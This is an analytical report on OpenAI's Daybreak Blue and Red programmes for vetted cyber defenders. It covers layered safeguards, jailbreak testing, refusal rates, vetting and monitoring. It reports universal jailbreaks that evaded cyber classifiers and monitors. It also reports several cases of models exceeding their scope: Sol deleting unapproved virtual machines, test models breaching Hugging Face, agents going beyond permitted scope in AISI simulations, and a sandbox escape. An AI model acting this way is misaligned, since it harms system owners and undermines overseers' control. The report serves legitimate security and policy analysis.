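2. If Sol starts to answer, classifiers read its *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces text. When the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer. A separate check then decides whether to block it or let it continue. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for Sol and Terra, and Luna does without them.
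3. Every conversation also goes through the kind of two-stage filter that OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex, a fast topic classifier followed by a slower reasoning monitor. For people without trusted access, it blocks large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of exploit chains.
4. If the criminal keeps trying, the account itself comes under review, first by software and sometimes by a person. OpenAI may watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban it.

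Some of these parts overlap. On Sol, for instance, the topic classifiers also use activations. OpenAI trains the refusals and the filters to catch similar things, so one may still stop a request that gets past another.

Many of OpenAI's customers build its models into their own products, so thousands of people can use the models through one account. These customers can attach an identifier to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

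The maintainer of the photo program would face the same obstacles if she had an agent search her own code and build exploits from what it found. OpenAI called enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool" and pointed defenders to trusted access. Daybreak Blue would later use that route to remove the filters but not the trained refusals.

### How much they catch

Sol's trained refusals did well on ordinary tests. OpenAI reports scores of 0.981 on requests drawn from real use and 0.998 on synthetic ones, up from 0.928 and 0.975 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's table does not name the measure, but it is probably the share of answers that stayed within policy. In OpenAI's general jailbreak tests, where simulated attackers adapt their requests over a conversation, Sol did only about as well as GPT-5.5.

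The classifier and the reasoning monitor together caught 80.6% of the high-risk cases in OpenAI's cyber test set and 94.8% in its biology set. OpenAI chose difficult cases for both sets, including borderline ones, so the miss rate in everyday use could be quite different.

OpenAI published no figure for how much legitimate security work the safeguards blocked, though it reported that Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology requests. When a cybersecurity request was blocked in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI offered users only the option of retrying it on a less capable model.

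The missing error rate is a serious gap. OpenAI was proud that its filters blocked more "potentially harmful activity", but a penetration tester's work can look harmful too, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from stopping criminals and how much from stopping defenders.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tried the best one on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. With blocking off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely weakened the model. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded 10% of the time at first, but never after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

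That last result covers only one attack. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Some let the model work on finding flaws and developing exploits independently for long stretches, with no apparent loss of ability. AISI's testers had advantages that criminals lack, since they could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and see at once how the classifiers had labelled each message.

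OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported before launch, but AISI expected to find more like them. Four private red-teaming companies had also tested the system, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings. The safeguards probably stop casual misuse and make a sustained attack harder. To stop a patient expert, OpenAI would have to rely heavily on noticing a suspicious account before the expert finished the work.

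### Finding flaws and exploiting them

OpenAI also argued that making Sol widely available would, for the time being, help defenders more than attackers, because the GPT-5.6 models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It warned that this advantage might shrink as the models improved at attacking.

The test results support part of the argument. In VulnLMP, Sol found promising flaws in well-defended software but could not turn them into complete attacks. Irregular found that Sol was weak against hardened targets and could not reliably carry out many kinds of operation from start to finish. It performed worse when it had to keep a long plan coherent or make quick decisions.

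There is less evidence on fixing flaws. All six cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI ran itself for the system card test whether a model can find, reproduce or exploit flaws, and none requires it to write a patch. Codex Security's record offers some evidence of repairs, but those OpenAI counted in June came before Sol's general release.

The argument also depends on the target. Sol failed mostly against well-defended software and networks, and many organisations lack such defences. A small business with an unmonitored network is much more like The Last Ones, which Sol usually completed.

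One of Irregular's tests showed that a security fix can help an attacker. The laboratory asked Sol to break out of a sandboxed program whose source code was public. Sol found that the developers had added a fix to the code 55 minutes before the test began, and that the installed version lacked it. It worked out what the fix was for, built an exploit chain and escaped about five hours after the developers had made the change. The developers' next release, which included the fix, came out four days later.

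OpenAI's claim seems right for well-defended targets in July 2026, but it is doubtful for systems whose owners are slow to update.

### Models that went beyond the test

The system card also reported that, in coding work, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what its user intended, although this remained rare. In one example, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those.

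Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing, including Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

On 3 August AISI told OpenAI about another problem. In a test that began on 25 July, AI agents had gone beyond the permitted scope 19 times, all inside controlled simulations. OpenAI said two cases involved Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed security incidents around this time. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu, describes lawmakers increasing their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill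 Switch" bill.

These incidents matter for Daybreak because identity checks do not address them. An honest, carefully vetted tester can still lose control of an agent that ignores the limits of the job.

### The notice of 7 August

OpenAI published its warning about Astra on a Friday, three days before it expanded Daybreak. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. It based this conclusion on the views of experts and on several days of internal tests, which it said showed large advances in cybersecurity and agentic coding, but it gave no scores. It also stated that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

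OpenAI had taken the same kind of precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The possible consequences were greater this time because a Critical rating affects development as well as release.

OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security controls. These included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and tools, and better protection for the model's *weights*, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert a security team that can interrupt dangerous activity.

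OpenAI later said that it had continued smaller-scale work on Astra under the stricter controls, but had held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs intended for future versions of the model. The main run restarted on 28 August. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The framework requires development to halt when a model reaches Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI had said only that Astra might reach that level.

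A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* also reports that officials had briefed selected companies that week on a framework for evaluating models before release, but that companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would get access to their models. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra.

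Axios suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risks. The slowdown had started before the notice. Earlier that week, OpenAI's Michael Dalton said at the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". On 18 August, OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards throughout training.

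OpenAI still meant to release Astra. Its notice gave no date, but the company hoped that models like Astra would reach people "responsibly and broadly" and argued that they should help defenders find flaws before attackers did. By 1 September it had settled on a compromise, which Fried (2026) described in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* as a broad release that reserved the model's full power for a limited group of testers.

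## What Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red unlock, from 10 August 2026

Three days after its notice about Astra, OpenAI loosened restrictions on a less capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them Sol without its system-level cyber filters. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further, partly to make it refuse less.

Daybreak Red is the higher tier and required separate approval from OpenAI. Organisations with that approval could see the settings for both tiers on their accounts, while those with only Blue saw just the Blue setting. The names seem to follow the security industry's habit of calling defenders the blue team and simulated attackers the red team.

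### The models and the work they are for

OpenAI recommended Blue as the starting point for most defenders. It said the tier was suitable for finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Blue covers general-purpose models, and Sol was the only one of these that OpenAI named in the August announcement.

Blue is a way of using Sol rather than a separate model. Software developers could request it as "gpt-daybreak-blue", but according to an OpenAI help page from the weeks after the launch, this was an alias for the same Sol that other customers used. OpenAI's systems treated a request differently depending on whether an administrator had turned Daybreak on for that project. The maintainer of the photo program from the earlier example could therefore send Sol the same question from two projects and have it answered in the one with Daybreak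 turned on but blocked in the other.

Red covers models that OpenAI trains specially for security. OpenAI intended the tier for authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing, and invited teams that develop exploits or do red teaming to apply. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), a post for security companies published the same day, calls this work more specialised and "closely governed".

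At launch, Red included two Cyber models, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* lists both, and OpenAI labelled GPT-5.5-Cyber as Red in its own comparisons. Organisations that already had GPT-5.5-Cyber, or any other access through Trusted Access for Cyber, still had to apply for Red before they could use GPT-5.6-Cyber.

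In practice, Red mostly meant GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red* lists it as the default model behind the tier's alias. The model accepts text and images and can use a command line, search the web, operate a computer and apply changes to code. These tools let it carry out long tasks as an agent instead of only advising a person. Customers cannot fine-tune it, so they cannot train away its remaining refusals.

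Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began offering the model to eligible customers on 12 August. AWS's *Daybreak Red* lists the model's supported uses as vulnerability research, exploit reproduction and "mitigation development". A mitigation, such as the sandbox around the photo program, makes a flaw harder to exploit even if the flaw is still there. AWS charged $13.75 per million input tokens and $82.50 per million output tokens.

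### What stays switched on

Daybreak Blue lifts filters but leaves Sol's trained refusals in place, because OpenAI cannot switch those off for one customer. OpenAI said, for example, that Sol would still refuse to do penetration testing of production systems. Daybreak Red therefore needs a separately trained model.

One of OpenAI's example prompts asked for code to get past an operating system's protection for stored secrets and read data that a browser had saved. Red teams use such tools to test what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop, but criminals also use them to steal data. GPT-5.6-Cyber offered a method. Sol refused in almost the same words with its filters on and through Blue, which suggests that the model itself was responsible for both refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, so even within Red the answer depended on which model the customer chose.

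Blue is best understood as lifting the filters that most often interrupt legitimate defence while leaving some automatic checks running, so the announcement's claim that it "removes those guardrails" is also a little too simple. On its help page, OpenAI told approved customers that Daybreak "does not remove every safeguard". They could still meet system-level messages that blocked, slowed or rerouted a request if it looked high-risk or was too ambiguous, if they had selected a standard model by mistake, or if another control in the product still applied. By November, OpenAI was describing Blue as "reduced refusals" and noting that most existing safeguards continued to apply.

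Customers can usually tell a filter's block from a trained refusal. A filter produces a warning, an error code or an answer from a weaker model, while a trained refusal is an ordinary reply in which the model declines to help. An unexpected filter block may mean that the project wasn't set up properly, which an administrator can fix. If Sol declines a request through Blue, changing the settings won't help, and the customer has to rephrase the request, do the work another way or apply for Red.

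### Five more requests in every thousand

OpenAI built a test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, to measure how much less GPT-5.6-Cyber refused. The test consists of requests for advanced work, such as developing exploit chains, escalating privileges and bypassing authentication (getting into a system without valid credentials). OpenAI ran each model at the highest reasoning level available to the public.

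| Model and access | Completion rate | Completed per 1,000 requests | Not completed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard filters | 1.5% | 15 | 985 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% | 20 | 980 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, in Daybreak Red | 57.3% | 573 | 427 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, in Daybreak Red | 95.0% | 950 | 50 |

Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) compares the new model's 95% completion rate with standard Sol's 1.5%. That gap combines the effects of removing filters and retraining the model, and the figure for Blue lets us separate them. Standard Sol completes 15 requests per thousand. Removing the filters adds about five, and switching from Sol accessed through Blue to GPT-5.6-Cyber adds another 930.

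GPT-5.6-Cyber leaves 5% of requests uncompleted, down from 42.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Even the gain of five is uncertain, because OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of requests in the test. If there were 200, for example, the difference between 1.5% and 2.0% would be a single request, which could easily be due to chance.

Sol's filters overlap with its trained refusals, so removing them makes no difference when Sol would decline a request anyway. The small effect of removing them therefore doesn't show that they block little. A fairer test would put the filters around GPT-5.6-Cyber and count how many of its 950 completed requests they stopped. The filters might stop most of those requests, but OpenAI did not publish that result with the launch.

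The order in which OpenAI removes the restrictions matters for the same reason. Removing only the filters does little for someone who wants an exploit chain, because Sol is still trained to refuse such requests. Blue can be enough for someone whose request Sol would otherwise answer, since the filters may be the only obstacle.

### What a completed request means

The test contains few, if any, requests of that second kind. OpenAI designed it around advanced and sensitive work, where it expected GPT-5.6-Cyber to differ most from Sol. A request to explain a suspicious line in a server log, or to check whether a patch covers every kind of image file, would not belong in it. We can therefore infer very little from the 2.0% about how useful Blue is for code review or incident response.

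OpenAI could have measured that by running ordinary defensive requests through both standard Sol and Blue, then counting how many the filters wrongly stopped in each. It published no such comparison in August, and it had not published a false-alarm rate for Sol's cyber filters in July. OpenAI therefore gave no figure for the main benefit of the tier it recommended to most defenders.

News reports also differed on what the figures measured. OpenAI wrote that the test counts how often models "will respond" to the requests, and Axios also reported the figures as response rates. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* interprets the change as a difference in compliance rather than "raw intelligence". But CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that Sol "succeeded" in 1.5% of requests, and cites this to support the claim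 that GPT-5.6-Cyber is significantly more capable of malicious work.

The Next Web's reading is right. OpenAI found that Sol through Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard setting of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known browser flaw into a full exploit. That result would be very unlikely if Sol had the skill for only 2% of advanced requests. Sol also evidently accepted these exploit development tasks, which OpenAI ran in isolated environments, so whether it refuses a request probably depends on the wording and setting as well as the subject.

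OpenAI also didn't explain how it decided that a model had completed a request, or whether anyone ran the code. If an answer with a broken exploit counts as complete, researchers will get less from the model than 95% suggests. If, hypothetically, six in ten of its completed answers worked, a researcher would get about 570 useful results from a thousand requests, rather than 950. That is still far more than they would get from a model that declines nearly all of them.

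More seriously, the test has no counterpart made up of harmful requests, and a model that agreed to everything would score 100%. To find out whether GPT-5.6-Cyber can still tell legitimate requests from criminal ones, OpenAI would need to give it the same kinds of task with clear signs of crime, such as a user who mentions that the target's owner does not know about the work. A model that completed 95% of the legitimate requests and refused 90% of the criminal ones would get the same published score as a model that completed 95% of both, though the second would be much more dangerous in the hands of someone who had fooled OpenAI's vetting.

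OpenAI had published scores for how well Sol kept to its cyber policy, but the August announcement included none for GPT-5.6-Cyber, only a promise of a system card with further evaluations. It is also unclear why the model failed to complete 50 of every 1,000 requests. They might be requests that a careful model should decline, or the model might still be making the needless refusals that OpenAI was trying to remove.

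### Choosing a tier for four security jobs

**Reviewing new code** often needs neither tier. The maintainer of the photo program can ask standard Sol to review a change before she releases it and to write the missing size check. OpenAI includes secure code review and patching among the uses of its models with standard safeguards. She has more reason to apply for Blue if she wants an agent to search the whole program for flaws, because Sol's standard filters block large-scale vulnerability research by agents.

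**Responding to a break-in** belongs in Blue. Suppose a website operator finds that somebody uploaded a malicious picture and left an unfamiliar program on the server. The operator has to paste the attacker's code and commands into the model to find out what they did. A filter may classify this material as preparation for an attack. Sol's trained refusals are less of a problem here, since the operator is only asking for an explanation.

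Hugging Face seems to have had this difficulty when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Blue "fixes the gap" that had left the platform's responders unable to use frontier models during the incident. This is an outside opinion, not a test result, and some of Blue's remaining checks could still hinder responders. But Goller identifies a benefit that the completion rate doesn't measure. An organisation that waits for an emergency to apply may have to deal with the intruder before OpenAI has reviewed its request.

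**Testing a patch or a suspected flaw** can fall under either Blue or Red. If a maintainer wants to confirm that the new version of her program no longer crashes on an image a researcher sent her, Blue should be enough, because OpenAI lists patch validation under that tier. With the access that preceded Blue, GPT-5.5 even wrote the React exploit in May.

OpenAI intended Red for exploit validation, such as when a researcher has found a new crash and wants to know whether an attacker could use it to take over a server. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that Blue does not support this work, but Sol's results on ExploitBench suggest that the boundary is less strict in practice. A team that already has Blue might as well try Sol first, and apply for Red if it keeps getting refusals.

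**A penetration test of a live website** needs Red, since no setting in Blue makes Sol less likely to refuse. SiliconANGLE reports that customers cannot use GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for weak points in production systems, but OpenAI says Sol is the model that refuses such work.

Security companies in OpenAI's partner programme can use either tier on a client's behalf, so the website's owner does not need their own access to Red. OpenAI gives access to the model to the partner, not the client. Whoever runs the test still needs the owner's permission.

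OpenAI recommends running security work in isolated environments "without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet", but a test of a live website has to reach the website. A cautious tester could have GPT-5.6-Cyber build and test an exploit on a copy of the site, then let a person decide what to run on the original. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, thought the model might be most useful to teams that already define and supervise their tests tightly. Goller said customers need to see what the agent is doing and restrict which machines it can reach, because that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model".

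## Who qualifies for access and on what conditions

Access to Daybreak Blue or Daybreak Red requires OpenAI's approval, and the proof required depends on the applicant. The researcher who found the flaw in the photo program applies in her own name and proves her identity. A company that runs a photo-sharing website applies through an administrator and may have to prove it is a genuine business. A small shop that hires a consultancy to test its website doesn't have to prove anything to OpenAI, because the consultancy holds the access.

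### An independent researcher

Suppose the researcher applies in November 2026. She must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid ChatGPT plan. Before she can start the identity check, she must also turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter sign-in setting, and register at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical security key. OpenAI then signs her out of all her devices, and she signs back in with one of the new methods.

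She then takes the identity check, which Persona has run for OpenAI since February. After passing it, she chooses which hardware key to use for Daybreak and waits for a decision. OpenAI tells applicants that finishing these steps does not guarantee approval. It also considers the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A record of responsible disclosure, which the December 2025 pilot required, is not among the published requirements but would presumably still help her.

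Individuals whom OpenAI approves get access to the Blue tier. In August, OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red. A few individuals had Red access as an exception.

OpenAI said in August that refused applicants could not retry or appeal. By November they could try again if the verification page offered another attempt, but support staff could not overturn the result or explain the checks behind it.

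Around the time of the August launch, OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed Blue from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and asked those users to reapply under the current rules, but did not promise to restore their access. It did not say how many accounts were involved, or whether the fault had given access to people who did not qualify.

Some people also fit neither the individual nor the company route. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, the setting is unavailable on enterprise-managed accounts and on accounts that use a web domain claimed by an organisation. An employee who joined TAC individually with a work address might therefore be unable to meet the new rules. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a member since mid-April describes this problem.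 OpenAI's support staff suggested using a personal address. The member opened a new account and completed Persona's check, but was then told that the identity could not be verified or the account was ineligible. This is one person's report, but the restriction on work addresses makes it plausible.

### A company's security team

Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an owner of the photo-sharing company's ChatGPT workspace or API organisation has to apply for access. The API organisation is the account through which the company's software uses the models. By late November, any employee could start an application, but an administrator still had to approve and submit it. For access to Red, the owner asks the company's OpenAI representative.

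OpenAI may ask a company about its security capabilities, the defensive work it plans to do and the account it expects to use. On its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI also asks whether the applicant is a government body or is working for one. Governments now have a separate form.

Persona may then email the company's contact for a "Know Your Business" check to verify the company's identity. After that, OpenAI does its own check of whether the company is eligible and suitable. It can approve the company for Blue, Red or both, but a large contract does not guarantee approval. Critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can ask for help with the cost through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, which doesn't guarantee access either.

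Employees of an approved company cannot use Daybreak until the owner turns it on for particular staff or for an API project. To use Red, the company must also enforce single sign-on, which means employees log in through a system the company controls. If a penetration tester leaves, the company can cut off the account centrally.

This arrangement leaves much of the vetting to the enterprise customer. OpenAI's confirmation specifies which users it has approved, but OpenAI may verify an enterprise as a whole instead of checking each employee's identity. A dishonest analyst at an approved bank might therefore get access without showing OpenAI a passport, while the independent researcher has to show one. The bank presumably checked the analyst when it hired them, and OpenAI has to trust that it did so properly.

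### A consultancy's client

The photo-sharing company may use Daybreak only for its own security work. OpenAI excludes "externally offered security services" from this kind of approval. A consultancy that wants to use the models for paying clients needs to join the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program.

The shop's owner therefore deals with the consultancy. They agree on which systems the consultancy may test and what it may do to them. A careful consultancy will also want evidence that the shop controls the website or has permission from whoever does. The shop then receives the findings and perhaps help with repairs. It never gets a login for the model, and OpenAI says that access "remains with the approved partner".

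OpenAI chooses the partners. According to its *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, a firm submits an expression of interest, and OpenAI contacts it if its proposed work looks like a good fit. The firm then builds and tests its service, including the safeguards, with OpenAI's engineers before offering it to clients. The service can take two forms. In a managed service, the firm's trained staff operate the model and the client receives the result. In a product integration, the firm builds the model into a security product that gives customers selected outputs for a limited set of tasks.

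The rules are less clear for a freelance penetration tester. OpenAI lets members test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission, which seems to cover a freelancer hired by the shop. But it also bars members from extending Daybreak to third-party customers, which, read strictly, could rule out paid work for clients. The wording for companies is much clearer.

### What changed for partners between June and August

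When OpenAI launched the partner programme on 22 June, it showed the logos of 28 firms. The firms could use GPT-5.5 with TAC in their products and services, but the announcement did not offer them GPT-5.5-Cyber for that purpose. On 10 August, OpenAI said partners could have Blue or Red, depending on their needs and the work involved.

The August post names 16 firms:

- **Security and services firms:** Accenture, IBM, Capgemini, Cognizant, EY, KPMG, PwC, NCC Group and SpecterOps
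- **Technology firms:** Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos, Akamai, Fortinet and Cloudflare

All 16 partners named in August had been among the 28 named in June, so the expansion mainly changed what partners could use. A consultancy limited to GPT-5.5 with TAC in June could now apply for a model that OpenAI had trained for penetration testing. The other 12 may still be partners, since OpenAI presented the August names as examples. Its programme page also lists Red Hat, which appeared in neither announcement.

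The partners Cloudflare, Tenable and TrendAI were at different stages of using OpenAI's models. In statements about GPT-5.5 on the programme page, Cloudflare said it was using the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems, while Tenable was still evaluating how it might help. Only TrendAI described a use for customers, saying it built OpenAI's models into its security platform so that customers would benefit without dealing with the models directly.

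TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* describes a later arrangement called the Daybreak Defense Network. The network still offers a choice between product integrations and managed services, and its members include Cisco and Okta.

### Published and unpublished criteria

OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" in April, but those it has published since then are uneven.

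| Subject | What OpenAI publishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Individuals must pass a check and be at least 18 | The checks behind a refusal |
| Account | Individuals need a paid plan, Advanced Account Security and a hardware key | Little of importance |
| Location | Daybreak is unavailable in some regions | A list of those regions |
| Risk | OpenAI considers risk and restricts "high-risk entities" | How it identifies them |
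| Intended use | Examples of suitable work for each tier | How it decides borderline cases |
| Benefit to others | The applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity counts | What evidence it accepts, and how much |
| Company suitability | Internal checks follow any business verification | What those checks cover |

OpenAI is precise about requirements that a computer can check, such as age or the type of security key, but much vaguer about those that may need a person's judgement. For example, the researcher can't find out whether three well-documented bug reports would be enough to get her approved.

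Keeping some of the tests secret makes it harder for criminals to tailor applications to pass them, but it also means honest applicants may not know what to correct after a refusal. Publishing the list of excluded regions would probably reveal little, since applicants in those regions find out when they apply.

The criteria were already this vague before OpenAI introduced the new tiers. In June, it gave the same broad factors for TAC and said that approval was not automatic.

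### Keeping approved accounts out of other hands

A criminal who would fail the identity check can try to steal the account of a researcher who has passed it. In a typical *phishing* attack, the criminal sends the researcher a link to a copy of ChatGPT's login page. When she types in her password and the code from her phone, the criminal enters both on the real site.

A *passkey* prevents this. Her device or security key holds a secret that it uses only with the genuine website, so she has nothing to type into the fake one. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (30 April 2026) describes an optional setting that requires passkeys or physical keys. The setting also disables passwords and recovery by email or text message, since a thief who controlled her email could otherwise use it to get in. It shortens sessions, which gives a thief less time to use a stolen one, and alerts her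 to new logins.

Individual TAC members had to turn this setting on to meet the 1 June sign-in rule, but a passkey stored in software was enough. On 9 July, OpenAI announced that individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey by 1 September or return to default access.

The stricter rule deals with passkeys that can be copied. Many people store passkeys in a password manager or cloud account that syncs them between devices, and a thief who breaks into that account may be able to take them. A qualifying hardware key never releases its secret, and it must identify its model when the researcher registers it so that OpenAI can check it. OpenAI rejects two TrustKey models, the T110 and T120.

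Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that the rule will disrupt criminals who create, test and resell compromised accounts. Yubico sells security keys and offers them to OpenAI's users at a discount, so it has an interest in the rule. The argument still seems sound for stolen logins, because a password sold online is useless without the key.

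The deadline for the sign-in requirement appears to have moved from 1 September to 1 October for existing individual members. OpenAI's August announcement gave the earlier date, and Yubico (2026) announced that the requirement had taken effect then, but OpenAI's later help pages give the October date. Yubico also described the rule as covering every TAC member, but it applies only to those who joined individually. Organisations have their own sign-in requirements.

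Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* describes several problems with requiring hardware passkeys. A program that calls the model automatically cannot touch a key, so someone has to sign in by hand at least once. If that sign-in then covers many requests, a thief can steal the open session without the key. Forrester also points to the cost of buying and replacing keys, and to countries where people may be unable to get them. It thinks software passkeys tied to one device, combined with continuous checks on the user, could be more convenient.

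The rule doesn't cover company accounts, so automation is less of a problem for companies. Shorter sessions reduce the risk of session theft but don't eliminate it. Yubico extended its discounted bundle to ten more countries on 1 September, including Egypt, Japan and Mexico. OpenAI also accepts qualifying keys from other makers, but researchers in countries where no supplier will deliver still can't get one.

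If the researcher loses her hardware key and has no other way to sign in, she can use a recovery key that she saved during setup, but she then has to wait 48 hours. If she loses the recovery keys too, she may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the setting. OpenAI deliberately withholds that ability so that a thief can't talk a support worker into handing over the account. OpenAI requires only one hardware key for Daybreak, but anyone who might have to respond to an emergency would be wise to register a spare.

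### Monitoring and data retention

OpenAI monitors approved users to catch misuse that its earlier checks did not prevent. Monitoring can also reveal when an agent has gone beyond its instructions. In August, OpenAI said it would introduce improved monitoring within weeks but did not describe the changes.

Misuse is harder to spot when a customer has zero data retention, because OpenAI's staff have no stored conversations to review. Automatic safety systems still check each interaction, but only individually. Suppose someone asks on Monday how a particular payroll program stores its passwords, on Wednesday how to get past its login page, and on Friday how to copy a large database without setting off alarms. Each question could come from a defender, but together they look more like preparation for a theft.

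A company that wants zero data retention has to request it separately, because Daybreak approval does not include it. The request has to cover the exact API organisation and service the company will use.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a possible solution called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store the content on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys only the customer held. In both versions, OpenAI's staff would learn the category and severity of a suspected problem but not see the prompts.

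The system would let a defender keep an unpatched flaw confidential while still detecting suspicious patterns. But if it wrongly flags a penetration tester as a criminal, OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversation to check. The customer can investigate using its own records, but may have to share some of the confidential material to show that the work was legitimate. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September. By November, it required Private Safety Processing for projects that combined zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber, a later specialised model.

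### Permission to test a particular system

In May, OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence in who was using a model, which systems they were targeting and whether the work was authorised. Identity checks and security keys mainly address who the user is.

The consultancy might have a signed contract to test the shop's website while another company runs the payment page. Verified testers using Red could then attack that page without permission, perhaps without realising it. Persona's check of the consultancy's registration cannot prevent this, and the model receives only the address it is told to test.

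OpenAI relies partly on promises. It lists legal attestations among its controls, and all approved users must agree to its Cyber Abuse Policy. The policy forbids compromising a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also covers dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or "in excess of granted authorization". The attack on the payment page would break this rule even though the rest of the test was legitimate. These promises won't stop someone determined to lie, but they give honest testers a reason to check their contracts and give OpenAI clear grounds for removing access.

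The limits on approved use also guard against access spreading to people OpenAI has never vetted. If the photo-sharing company connected Daybreak to a public chatbot, any visitor could send requests to a model with fewer filters. OpenAI therefore tells members not to resell access, pass on outsiders' requests or build Daybreak into products for customers, unless they do so through the partner programme. It also ties approval to a named organisation, workspace or API project. Companies cannot enable Daybreak on their default API project, which makes it easier to keep security work separate from other work.

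OpenAI requires members to stay within their authorisation, but it mostly just encourages the technical measures that would keep an agent within those limits. It recommends isolated environments, and in August it advised customers to specify the permitted systems and actions and to enforce those limits through the agent's permissions. It also "strongly" encouraged Codex users to switch from full access to automatic review, which checks actions that need higher permissions before they run and can block destructive ones. None of these measures was a condition of access. Safeguards for partners vary with the work, and OpenAI says they "can include" defined scopes, logging and human oversight.

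OpenAI may ask applicants what kind of work they intend to do, but its published process does not require them to submit proof of the system owner's permission before each test. Such a requirement would slow the work down, and OpenAI would have to judge thousands of contracts, some confidential. It would also be hard to apply to open-source software, which researchers can usually download and study on their own computers without asking anyone.

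In June, OpenAI announced a plan to collect details of the systems companies run or protect, which could help here. If the payment company had supplied its server addresses, OpenAI could in principle notice that the consultancy was attacking someone else's system and intervene. The shop might get similar protection through its consultancy without its own account. A business that neither takes part nor has a partner protecting it would still depend on the tester to respect the contract.

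## GPT-5.6-Cyber: its training, its test results and the flaws it found

The damage a dishonest or careless member of Daybreak Red could do depends largely on GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's completion-rate test measured how readily the model helps with advanced attacks, not how skilled it is. Its results on skill tests were more mixed, and plain GPT-5.6 Sol did better on two of the four that OpenAI reported in August.

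### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training Sol further so that it would refuse fewer higher-risk dual-use requests and perform better on specialised tasks such as finding zero-days and developing exploit chains.

Sol was weak at exploit chains. In July, OpenAI had defended Sol's wide release partly by arguing that the GPT-5.6 models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. That argument applies less to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has extra training in exploitation, so it makes sense that OpenAI kept it in the more closely vetted tier.

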